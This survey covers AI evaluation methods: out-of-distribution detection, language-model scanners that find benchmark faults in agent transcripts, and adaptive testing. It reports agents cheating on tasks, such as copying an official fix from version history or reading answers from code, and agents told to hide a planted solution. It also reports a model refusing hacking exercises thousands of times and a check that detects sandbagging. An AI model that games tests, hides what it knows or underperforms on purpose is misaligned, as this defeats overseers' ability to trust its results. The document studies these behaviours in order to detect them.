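*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that researchers can test a detector on inputs unlike the training data by leaving some classes out of training or using images from another collection. The choice matters a great deal. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) gives results for a detector built on a model that handles both images and text. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small images in 10 and 100 classes.

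| Familiar images | Near misses | AUROC | FPR95 | Clearly foreign images | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | NINCO, hand-picked hard cases | 84.2% | 60.9% | Textures | 96.7% | 18.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 84.2% | 60.1% | Handwritten digits | 99.97% | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 91.8% | 37.3% | Handwritten digits | 100% | 0% |

The detector separates handwritten digits from photographs almost perfectly, but few applications need that. An error rate of about 60% when unfamiliar inputs resemble the training data would make it unreliable, whichever group of inputs the 60% refers to.

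Some of the gap on ImageNet comes from how the standard benchmark groups the foreign collections. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that the benchmark sorts them into near and far by how hard they are to detect. But it sorts the CIFAR collections by how similar the images and their subjects are, and the gap there is just as clear.

How well a detector works also depends on the classifier it is attached to. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods. The kind of foreign image accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of detector and training method accounted for another 21%, far more than either did alone. Several detectors did best, or nearly so, on the standard version of the network, which their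 developers had probably used.

Detection did not always improve as the classifier became more accurate. Average AUROC rose with classifier accuracy up to 76%, the accuracy of the standard version, then fell slightly as more elaborate training raised accuracy further. A team that retrains its classifier therefore needs to test the detector again, even if the new classifier makes fewer mistakes.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

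Li, Lu and colleagues object to using class probability, energy or distance to detect unfamiliar inputs, because none of them measures whether an input came from a different distribution. Class probability and energy measure how the classifier chooses among the labels it knows, and distance measures whether the classifier's features for the input are unusual.

Their examples show detectors flagging familiar images as foreign and missing foreign ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so the classifier rightly spreads probability over several labels. Detectors based on logits separated these ordinary photographs from foreign ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. On images of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, the same detectors did no better than chance. Detection based on distance had an AUROC of 53.7% on the dogs that resembled cats, barely better than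 chance.

They also estimated how well any detector based on internal features could do, by training a simple classifier on both familiar and foreign examples. Even with this help, and with the largest model they tried, its AUROC was more than five points short of perfect on a difficult collection. They call the remaining error irreducible, which seems too strong, because their classifier could only draw a straight boundary and a more flexible one might have separated the images better. Their finding about irrelevant features is more convincing. Keeping only the most useful directions in the features raised the distance detector's AUROC by more than ten points on average, but the best directions for one foreign collection made detection worse on others, so nobody can choose them without knowing what the foreign inputs will look like.

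An operator may care more about whether the classifier will be wrong than about where an input came from. Krumpl and colleagues tested how well detectors identify both. The table gives average AUROCs for three detectors, including one that uses the distance to the nearest training examples and another, GRAM, that uses statistics from many layers of the network.

| Detector | Wrong answers from right ones, familiar images | Foreign images from familiar ones classified correctly | Foreign images from familiar ones classified wrongly |
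|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| Nearest training examples | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

GRAM detects foreign images well but is no better than chance at predicting mistakes on familiar ones. Class probability predicts mistakes much better, but it often doesn't separate difficult familiar images from foreign ones. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) reports the same pattern across recent studies, finding that methods tuned to detect foreign inputs are generally worse at predicting failures.

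One reply is to use two scores. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accept an answer only if the input looks familiar enough and the classifier is confident enough in its label, with a separate threshold for each. On their main measure, this can't do worse than using one score, because a low enough threshold stops the other score from having any effect. That guarantee is slightly optimistic because they choose the best pair of thresholds using the test data. Adding the second score helped noticeably with images clearly unlike the training data, but only marginally with images that resembled it.

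Another approach is to give the classifier an extra class for "none of these". *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* proves that, with a suitable design, the extra class scores higher than the original ones when inputs are far enough from the training data. This solves the mathematical problem that Hein and colleagues identified, but not the problem of near misses. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". The network then put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

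Developers can also train a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a large collection of images from outside its known classes. In a test by Li, Lu and colleagues, this improved detection on most collections but not on handwritten digits. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of the known classes, which the classifier should have handled. Larger models trained on more data detect unfamiliar images better, though progress is slow on images that closely resemble the known classes but don't belong to them.

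The objection is convincing for inputs that differ only slightly from the training data. It matters less for inputs that are clearly different. The classifier hasn't been tested on those, so there are no grounds to rely on its answer, and an alarm can be useful even if that answer turns out to be right. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence than an alarm, because the detector is most likely to miss inputs that resemble the training data.

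### Acting on an alarm

The person or system that receives an alarm must be able to act on it. Lanus and Freeman, who write mainly about defence, describe a human operator or a separate system that monitors the AI and overrides it. The AI system can instead include its own check and disengage. They also describe a fuller cycle, in which the system detects an anomaly, assesses its severity and cause, recommends a response and monitors whether performance recovers.

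False alarms limit how well these methods work. At the setting Liu and colleagues use, 5% of familiar images raise an alarm. For a car that classifies ten images a second, that would be one false alarm every two seconds on average. Most alarms are also false when foreign inputs are rare, as in the crosswalk example. If one image in 1,000 is foreign, only about one in 75 alarms from the energy score would be real, given the study's average detection rate. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more foreign images.

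These rates come from public image collections and could be very different in a cockpit or a hospital. Ordinary inputs may vary more there, and the unfamiliar inputs that matter may closely resemble ordinary ones. Li, Sha and colleagues give the example of a fire detector, which must not confuse smoke with fog or steam. Missing a fire is dangerous, but frequent false alarms also make people lose trust in the detector.

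An alarm can be right that an input is unusual and still be unnecessary. Li, Lu and colleagues note that a medical model should ideally cope with images from a new hospital, not just flag them as different. Developers can avoid some needless alarms by finding out in advance which differences affect performance. Lanus and Freeman describe a study of models that detect aircraft in satellite images, in which researchers repeatedly left one combination of conditions out of the training data, trained a new model and tested it on the missing combination. Image resolution, type of landscape and time of day affected both the share of aircraft found and the share of detections that were correct. Season affected only the share found, and the camera's maximum angle affected neither, so an alarm about an unusual camera angle would probably have been unnecessary for these models.

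Language models accept almost any text, so developers usually monitor what the model does, for instance by scanning its transcripts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's Lindsey (2026) warns that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. He considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.

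## Reading transcripts for flaws in benchmarks

Transcripts can also expose faults in the tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which evaluators use to compare models. An agent may fail a task because a program it needs is missing or the answer key is wrong, or pass because a file contained the answer. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases from real failures and successes.

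### Faults behind the scores

UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) covers 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 hacking exercises. About 30% of one model's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and in these, 95% of the model's messages were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually typed the refusal into the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The benchmark scored these attempts as failures, so the pass rate was a poor measure of the model's hacking ability.

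The team found this by reading some failed attempts, plotting transcript lengths and searching for phrases. They used a language model to scan only a subset, one message at a time. Scanning 90 failed attempts for one statement cost about £30, so scanning all 6,390 attempts could have cost about £2,100 per statement.

Many faults don't affect transcript length. Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, lets a person describe a behaviour and has a language model look for it in thousands of transcripts. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares AI agents on nine benchmarks, used Docent on 2,184 transcripts. One of the benchmarks was TAU-bench, which tests customer-service agents. Its official software showed models worked examples, and the scan revealed that these included tasks from the test itself. The researchers had already spent about $1,000 on those runs and had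 to discard the results.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used Docent on the airline part of the same benchmark. They looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed and that stronger agents failed relatively more often. Two judge models then compared the transcripts with the official answers, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had an official answer that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had a database or grading error.

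In that study, an agent's score was the share of tasks it passed five times out of five. Leaving out the faulty tasks raised the average score of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of 1.6% on the tasks left out. Broken tasks would produce such a low score, but so would very hard ones, and removing either would raise the average. The manual check is therefore better evidence that the tasks were faulty than the rise in the average is. Another group had also found many of the same faults.

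The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses similar tools to find and fix cheating in its own evaluations, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

### Scanners for four faults

In July 2026 Mohl and colleagues published a test of how well scanners find faults in benchmarks compared with human reviewers. They built scanners for four faults:

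- Leaked answers: the agent can get the answer without doing the task.
- Broken tools: a tool, website or service that the task requires is unavailable.
- Guessable tasks: there are so few plausible answers that guessing often works.
- Unclear answer formats: a correct answer can fail because the instructions leave out something such as the units or the number of decimal places.

Each scanner is a prompt that runs in Inspect Scout, an open-source program that passes transcripts to a language model and collects its grades. The prompt defines the fault and asks for an explanation that cites messages by number. Dubois and colleagues recommend such citations because scanners sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript. At first, their refusal scanner also sometimes continued the hacking exercise instead of grading it.

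People and scanners used the same scale of severity.

| Grade | General meaning | Meaning for leaked answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No evidence of a fault | The agent doesn't appear able to reach the answer |
| 1 | Possible fault, but the evidence is inconclusive | The agent sees something unintended that may not help |
| 2 | Clear fault that doesn't appear to affect the result | The agent sees forbidden material, but not enough to pass |
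| 3 | Clear fault that affects whether the agent passes | The agent gets the answer and passes |

A grade of 2 or 3 counts as a flag.

Mohl and colleagues wrote and revised the prompts using a development set of transcripts, then froze them and measured their performance on a separate test set. Revising a prompt after each mistake gradually fits it to the transcripts used for revision, so its results on those transcripts will look too good. Both sets included CORE-Bench, in which agents reproduce published research results, and SWE-Bench Verified, in which they fix bugs in real software, but with different tasks in each set. Three other benchmarks appeared only in the test set.

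People reviewed test transcripts 742 times, checking for one of the faults each time. Because faults were rare, the researchers aimed for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark instead of sampling purely at random. They then weighted the results to represent the whole test set. For example, if reviewers read 25 of 400 unflagged transcripts, each one counts as 16, so a fault that the scanner missed in one of them counts as 16 missed faults.

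The weights can change the result a great deal. Using GPT-5.4, the scanner for unclear formats caught 14 of the 20 faults that reviewers confirmed, a sensitivity of 70%. Weighting lowered this to 25%, because each of the six misses represented many more unread transcripts than each hit did.

### How well scanners matched people

The main measure is the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

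F1 = 2 · precision · sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity).

F1 is low if either precision or sensitivity is low. The best scanner, GPT-5.4 looking for guessable tasks, had a precision of 0.62 and a sensitivity of 0.93, so its F1 was 0.74. The worst, Claude Sonnet 4.6 looking for broken tools, had a precision of 0.12 and a sensitivity of 0.17, so its F1 was 0.14. Yet that scanner classified 87% of transcripts correctly. Most transcripts had no broken tools, so a scanner that never flagged anything would have been right even more often.

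F1 depends only on whether a transcript gets a flag. Weighted kappa uses all four grades:

κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)² · O(i, j) / Σ(i − j)² · E(i, j).

Here O(i, j) is the share of transcripts that a person grades i and the scanner grades j. E(i, j) is the share expected by chance if both gave each grade as often as they actually did, but independently of each other. Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance-level agreement scores 0. A disagreement between grades 0 and 3 counts nine times as much as one between grades 0 and 1.

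| Fault | Scanner model | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessable tasks | GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Guessable tasks | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Leaked answers | GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Leaked answers | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Unclear formats | GPT-5.4 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Unclear formats | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
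| Broken tools | GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Broken tools | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

GPT-5.4 has a high kappa but a low F1 for unclear formats. This can happen when many disagreements are between grades 1 and 2, because these hardly affect kappa but change whether a transcript gets a flag. Several of the figures are very uncertain. For example, reviewers confirmed only ten cases of broken tools, so the 95% interval for Sonnet's F1 on that flaw runs from 0.00 to 0.33.

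The scanners did find real faults. In one CORE-Bench task, the agent had to run three programs in order and then report the labels of the orange and blue lines in the final plot. The agent read both labels in the plotting program's code and reported them without running anything. The benchmark is supposed to test whether an agent can reproduce research, but this pass didn't show that the agent could. In a SWE-Bench Verified task, an agent found the official fix in the project's version history and copied it, including the comments.

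GPT-5.4 also raised a systematic false alarm on Tau2-bench, a successor to TAU-bench. In one of the benchmark's simulated customer-service conversations, one side asked which order contained a tablet, and the other gave the order number and tracking number. GPT-5.4 gave this a 3 for leaked answers, on the grounds that the agent should have had to look these details up. Sonnet 4.6 and the human reviewer gave it a 0 because exchanging such details is a normal part of the task. The development set contained no conversations with a user, so the researchers had no chance to correct the mistake.

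Both models flagged almost every transcript from CVE-Bench for leaked answers. Agents in that benchmark attack websites, so looking for secrets is the task. Dubois and colleagues advise revalidating a scanner whenever its model changes, and these errors suggest doing the same for each new benchmark.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose that GPT-5.4, with a measured sensitivity of 0.70 and specificity of 0.84, scans 1,000 transcripts, 5% of which contain a leaked answer.

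| | Faulty (50) | Not faulty (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 152 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 798 |

Only 35 of the 187 flags, about one in five, are correct. Most are false alarms, as with detectors of unfamiliar inputs. The flags still save work, because a person who read 187 randomly chosen transcripts would expect to find only about nine faults. An unflagged transcript has a 1.8% chance of being faulty, compared with 5% before the scan.

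If half of all transcripts were faulty, 81% of the same scanner's flags would be correct. This probably helps explain the much higher precision in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, where people checked samples of 31 to 49 flags for three behaviours and confirmed 87%, 94% and 100% of them. Some of those behaviours were common. In one benchmark, Docent found instruction violations in 67% of failed tasks.

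The share of transcripts flagged is also a poor estimate of the share that are faulty. Here it is 18.7%, when the true figure is 5%. In principle, a simple formula corrects this:

fault rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With the figures above, the estimated fault rate is 0.027/0.54, or 5%. But the 95% interval for the scanner's specificity runs from 0.82 to 0.86, and with the same flags, the estimate is 1.3% at the low end and 8.4% at the high end. To estimate the rate well, people have to review a sample of both flagged and unflagged transcripts, as Mohl and colleagues did.

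False alarms matter less when the aim is only to find and fix faults. One confirmed transcript is enough to show that a task has a fault, and each false alarm wastes only the time spent checking it. Kirgis and colleagues similarly argue that someone looking for a rare and dangerous action should mainly try to avoid misses, while someone studying how a behaviour affects success has to keep both misses and false alarms low.

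### How many clean transcripts are enough

If reviewers find no faults at all, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the fault rate, but only if they notice every fault. A reader with sensitivity s finds a fault in a random transcript with probability s · p, where p is the fault rate, so the number of clean transcripts needed rises from 3/p to

n ≈ 3/(sp).

The table gives the number of transcripts needed to rule out a fault rate of 5%.

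| Reader | Sensitivity | Transcripts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reader | 1.0 | 60 |
| Person, as Mohl and colleagues assume | 0.8 | 75 |
| Scanner, as Mohl and colleagues assume | 0.5 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 on unclear formats | 0.25 | 240 |
| Sonnet 4.6 on broken tools | 0.17 | About 350 |

The last figure is optimistic because the 95% interval for that scanner's sensitivity starts at zero. If its true sensitivity were zero, no number of clean transcripts would be enough.

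The calculation assumes that a person checks every flag and rejects the false ones. With a specificity of 0.84, a scanner would produce about 19 flags in 120 faultless transcripts. It also assumes that the transcripts are independent. Ten attempts at the same task share its faults, so they reveal much less about the rest of the benchmark than attempts at ten different tasks. Finally, it assumes that misses are random. If a scanner always overlooks one kind of leak, scanning more transcripts won't expose it.

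Many faults can remain even when reviewers find none. In a benchmark of 500 tasks with one transcript each, a fault rate just under 5% would mean up to 24 faulty transcripts.

### Why sensitivity is expensive to measure

All of these numbers depend on the reader's sensitivity, which can only be measured on transcripts known to be faulty. If m such transcripts give a sensitivity of s, the margin of error is about 1.96 · √(s(1 − s)/m). For a sensitivity of 0.70 and 100 faulty transcripts, the margin is about nine percentage points either way. If 5% of transcripts are faulty, somebody has to read about 2,000 to find 100.

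The misses are all among the unflagged transcripts, so reading only the flagged ones won't find them. In the example above, a reader would have to find 15 faults in 813 transcripts, or one in 54. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reported only precision for this reason. Mohl and colleagues aimed for 100 confirmed cases of each fault, but even with targeted sampling they found only 62 leaked answers, 20 unclear formats, 19 guessable tasks and 10 broken tools.

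The researchers also tried planting faults, as in auditing games. They put the correct solution in an agent's instructions and told the agent not to reveal that it had the solution. Agents often ignored it and did the work honestly, sometimes failing, so the transcripts contained little sign of the leak. When the instructions told agents to announce that they knew the answer or to search for it online, the scanners nearly always detected the cheating, but such open cheating is less realistic. The researchers used the planted faults to develop the scanners but excluded these faults from the reported results.

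### When the human grades are uncertain

The reviewers of the test set could see the scanners' output, whereas those who graded the development set could not. Dubois and colleagues recommend hiding the output from reviewers, who may otherwise defer to it. Performance usually falls when a tool moves from development to new data, but here weighted kappa was higher on the test set for seven of the eight combinations of fault and model. For GPT-5.4 on unclear formats, it rose from 0.19 to 0.74. The reviewers may have deferred to the scanners, which is a reason to treat the test results with caution, although differences in benchmarks and sampling between the two sets could also explain the increase.

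The human grades may also be wrong. Long transcripts full of code are hard to read, and the reviewers often reasonably disagreed about what counts as a fault. In one CVE-Bench task, the agent apparently remembered a secret key from its training data and used it to break in. This could be a leaked answer or legitimate use of public knowledge, and the reviewer and both scanners scored it 1. Measured sensitivity is too high if reviewers and scanners overlook the same faults, and measured precision is too low if reviewers wrongly reject correct flags.

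Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that language models used to check evaluations would themselves need checking. They reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out a long task. Results from Mohl and colleagues support this for guessable tasks, but much less for broken tools. To judge whether a tool is broken, a scanner has to know what the benchmark's designers intended. CORE-Bench deliberately leaves out some software so that agents have to install it, and GPT-5.4 often reported the missing software as a fault.

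Mohl and colleagues did not try to get the best possible performance from their scanners, and stronger models have come out since. They regard their results as a reasonable lower bound.

### Faults that leave no trace

A scanner can't find a fault that doesn't appear in the transcript, such as an error in the scoring program or a leaked answer that no agent opened. Finding these faults requires examining the benchmark's files.

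Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, built a tool called Auto Benchmark Audit to find flaws in benchmarks. One agent collects a benchmark's files, and another examines each task's instructions, software environment and grading. The second agent can also read transcripts, if there are any. Using only the files, the tool reported major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The share was 13.2% for mathematics benchmarks and 42.2% for safety benchmarks, where grading is often more complicated and may rely on a judge model.

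Not all of these flags are correct. People reviewed 56 of the flagged major faults and fully confirmed 73%, or 91% counting partial matches. To check for missed faults, Wang and colleagues compared the tool's findings with corrections that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had made independently. With access to transcripts, the tool found 14 of the 21 faults, which is consistent with a true sensitivity of about 45% to 83%. This test includes only faults that people had already noticed.

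Wang and colleagues compared audits with and without transcripts on eight benchmarks. Adding transcripts raised the share of tasks with a reported major fault by 8.5 percentage points on average. Audits of the files alone reported only about half as many major faults as audits with transcripts. But some problems, such as ambiguous task descriptions, were easier to see in the files, so the two methods work best together.

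The benefit of transcripts is less clear for BenchGuard, a similar tool that Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* According to Mohl and colleagues, adding full transcripts raised the share of known faults that one model found in a scientific benchmark from 83.3% to 91.7%, but the benchmark had only 12 known faults, so the model found just one more. Cost is not much of an obstacle to such audits, since Tu and colleagues audited 50 complex bioinformatics tasks for less than $15.

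## Choosing the next test from the results so far

Even a benchmark without faults is inefficient if every model has to answer every question. A strong model gets nearly all the easy questions right and a weak one gets nearly all the hard ones wrong, so those answers reveal little about either. Testers can use adaptive testing, the approach behind the search for near-collisions, to choose informative questions for each model. They also use earlier results to decide which new tests to write and when to stop.

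### Matching questions to ability

Exam designers call this computerized adaptive testing when they use it on people. It rests on item response theory, a statistical model of how test takers answer questions. In the usual version, the probability of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the test taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. If they are equal, the chance of a right answer is 50%. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply that chance rises with ability.

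The information in a question is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when the outcome is most uncertain, at P = 0.5. The information from separate questions adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is about one divided by the square root of the total. A standard error of 0.3 therefore requires total information of 1/0.3², or about 11. The table shows how many questions that takes if a = 1.5.

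| Question | Chance of a right answer | Information | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the model's ability | 50% | 0.56 | About 20 |
| One unit too easy | 82% | 0.34 | About 33 |
| Two units too easy | 95% | 0.10 | About 110 |

Discrimination matters too. A matched question with a = 0.75 carries only a quarter as much information as one with a = 1.5.

The tester doesn't know the model's ability, θ, at the start and has to estimate it during the test. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes the procedure as a loop: choose the question that gives the most information at the current estimate of θ, record the answer, update the estimate and choose again. A right answer usually leads to a harder question and a wrong one to an easier question. Strong and weak models may therefore both get about half their questions right, so the tester has to compare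 their estimated θ values instead of their percentages correct.

### What Fluid Benchmarking saved

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues applied this to six public benchmarks in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025). They estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination from the published answers of 102 language models, then tested six other models, each at 61 to 94 points during its training.

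The table compares three methods: random questions scored by percentage correct, random questions scored by estimated ability, and Fluid Benchmarking, which estimates ability and also chooses the questions. Rank error is how far a model's predicted rank is from its rank on a second benchmark for the same skill. Variation is how much the scores jump between successive points in training. Lower is better for both.

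| Questions | Rank error: random, % correct | Rank error: random, ability | Rank error: Fluid | Variation: random, % correct | Variation: random, ability | Variation: Fluid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Estimating ability accounts for most of the improvement in rank error, and it doesn't require an adaptive test. With 50 or more questions, most of the improvement in steadiness comes from choosing the questions.

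Hofmann and colleagues report that on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, their method beat random sampling on both measures with one fiftieth as many questions. The averages in the table support a smaller reduction. Fifty chosen questions did better than 500 random ones, but ten chosen questions, one fiftieth as many, did slightly worse than the 500.

The method also avoids many faulty questions. If a question's answer key is wrong, strong models are marked incorrect about as often as weak ones, so the question has low discrimination and the program rarely selects it. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set.

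A tester can also stop asking questions as soon as the estimate is precise enough. Hofmann and colleagues tried this on one model and stopped when the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. That took about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through, so any fixed number would have been too many at some points or too few at others.

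*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation, points out, however, that adaptive questions have to run one at a time, which takes longer than running them all at once. Different models also answer different questions, which makes results harder to compare directly or reproduce.

### Question difficulties from older models

An adaptive test depends on accurate estimates of a and b, which come from the results of existing models. Hofmann and colleagues point out that if none of these models solved certain questions, the program effectively gives them all the same maximum difficulty. A stronger new model soon reaches these questions, and the program can't distinguish those that are slightly too hard for it from those that are far too hard. They recommend updating the estimates regularly.

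Estimates can also be wrong for questions that earlier models did solve. If a new training method makes every question in the bank one unit easier for new models than the old records suggest, the ability estimate will be one unit too high. The standard error will still be 0.3, because it measures only the uncertainty from asking a limited number of questions, not the error in their difficulties.

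Two studies suggest that this is a serious problem, although they tested related methods rather than Fluid Benchmarking itself. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 ways to predict a full benchmark score from a few questions. The predictions were markedly less accurate for models stronger than those used to fit them, and few methods then beat the average score on a random sample of questions. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) similarly fitted methods to the weakest 50% or 70% of models and tested them on the strongest 30%. All but one of the methods that relied on earlier models' results did worse than random sampling. This limitation matters because the strongest new models are usually the ones people most want to test.

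Another problem is that AI benchmarks have many questions but few earlier models from which to estimate a and b, whereas human exams usually have thousands of test takers. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites a warning that data from 30 models give poor estimates. If a test then chooses the questions with the highest estimated discrimination, they tend to be ones whose discrimination is overestimated.

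Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, measured this effect by splitting their set of models in half. They selected the 25 AdvBench questions with the highest estimated discrimination in one half, then re-estimated those questions' discrimination in the other half, where it was only 28% as high. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised that figure to 68%.

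Random sampling avoids both problems and is often accurate enough. In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that scores from a random fifth of the questions differed from the full scores by an average of 2.1 percentage points across 44 text benchmarks, compared with 2.3 points for an established method based on item response theory.

Random samples occasionally produce much larger errors. Language models tend to fail the same questions, so a sample that happens to be easy is easy for nearly all of them, and testing more models doesn't average out the error. Ling, Zhong and colleagues therefore draw many random samples, try them on a few cheap models and keep the sample whose scores come closest to those models' scores on a larger pool of questions. This reduced the average error to 1.7 points.

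### Short tests of safety

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied item response theory to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models, using "ability" to mean a tendency to give the answer the benchmark rewards, such as refusing a harmful request. On three of the benchmarks, choosing about ten prompts adaptively gave estimates of the full score with 18% to 34% less error than choosing ten at random, at 1% to 3% of the cost of the full benchmark. The advantage shrank as the tests grew longer, and with 50 prompts, random sampling did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

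The researchers checked these results on models left out of the fitting, but chose those models at random, so they did not test whether the results hold for a newer generation. They warn that the same prompts may not be informative for future models, and that reproducing a benchmark score with less testing does not show that the score predicts safety in use.

Ten prompts are also very few. Ten safe answers alone are consistent with a model that gives harmful answers to as many as one prompt in four. The ability estimate can be more precise only because it assumes that the new model's strengths and weaknesses follow the same pattern as those of earlier models. If the model has a new weakness, such as obeying harmful requests in one language, the ten prompts may not test for it.

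A model's pattern of answers can be odd even when its total score looks normal, for example if it fails easy prompts and passes difficult ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used such patterns to look for sandbagging, which in their experiment meant acting more cautiously because of a test. They told models to be as cautious as possible, either on every prompt or only on some. With the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary models, the check caught at least 80% of the cases in which the model was cautious on only some prompts, in every version of the experiment, but only 35% of those in which it was cautious throughout. Comparing a model's ability with an earlier estimate caught most of the rest. A model trained to hide its sandbagging would probably be harder to catch than one following an instruction.

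All of this requires a bank of questions that many models have already answered. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that no such bank may exist for new benchmarks or safety-critical tasks. Without one, testers have to write new tests, and they can use earlier results to guide that work too.

### Writing tests near a boundary

*AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that writes tests for customer-service agents. It targets boundaries, where a small change in a request changes what the agent should do. For example, one airline's policy requires every flight in a reservation to have the same cabin class. The agent can agree to move both of a customer's business-class flights to economy, but it must refuse to move only the first.

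The tool sees the agent's replies but not its policy. It works as follows:

1. A language model plays the customer in 24 exploratory conversations.
2. The model extracts statements from the agent's replies, such as "the cabin class must be the same on all flights".
3. It writes a plain test for each of the leading statements.
4. It then combines statements with instructions for changing a test, such as omitting a required detail or approving only part of a proposed change.
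5. The tool runs each new test immediately, and a judge model marks the result as a pass, a fail or inconclusive. That verdict influences which instruction the tool chooses next.

In the retail tests, 126 statements and 91 instructions gave 11,466 possible pairs, but the tool could try no more than 400. It picks the statement whose wording differs most from those it has already used. It then picks the instruction with the highest value of

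u · v · 0.5ᵐ.

Here u is the estimated chance that the instruction will suit a statement, v is the estimated average reward from the resulting tests, and m is the number of times the tool has tried the instruction. Both estimates are deliberately optimistic when there are few results, so that the tool doesn't overlook unfamiliar instructions. An instruction with u = 0.9 and v = 0.95 that the tool has tried twice scores 0.21. An untried instruction with u = 0.5 and v = 0.8 scores 0.40, so the tool chooses the untried one.

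The reward is 1 for a pass, 0.5 for an inconclusive result and 0 for a fail. Searches in simulators do the opposite and reward failures. Lin and colleagues chose this scheme because a fail may come from a badly written test or a mistake by the judge, and they assume that the agent usually follows its policy. The drawback is that the tool may learn to avoid the instructions that expose real faults.

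### What the boundary tests found

Lin and colleagues tried the tool on airline, retail, telecom and banking agents from a successor to TAU-bench. It wrote 1,176 tests. A second model, which could read the agents' policies, judged 74.3% to 88.3% of the tests valid, depending on the field. When the researchers ran the finished tests again, 15 valid ones failed. A human expert confirmed that the agent was at fault in 12 of these, nine of them in retail. Ten of the 12 were tests made by changing an earlier test.

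AgentEval, an earlier tool that chooses all its targets in advance, produced six confirmed failures from 350 tests. That is a higher rate than the new tool's, though the numbers are too small to show a real difference. The new tool's clearer advantage is that it can write many more tests. In every field, a larger share of its tests than of AgentEval's also checked rules found in the agent's instructions, software or reference material.

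The adaptive part seems to have contributed little. The tool needed about 52 attempts to write 50 changed tests in both the airline and retail trials, compared with 75 and 71 when it chose pairs at random. But a version that kept its initial preferences regardless of the results needed only about 55 and 52, so most of the reduction came from those preferences. Learning may have improved the validity of the airline tests, which was eight percentage points lower without it, but each version had only three runs. None of the alternatives clearly found more failures.

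To check the model that judged validity, one of the researchers labelled 60 airline tests by hand. The model and the researcher agreed on 85.0% of them. With a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could be between about 74% and 92%. Two models from other companies agreed with the researcher on only about two thirds of the same tests.

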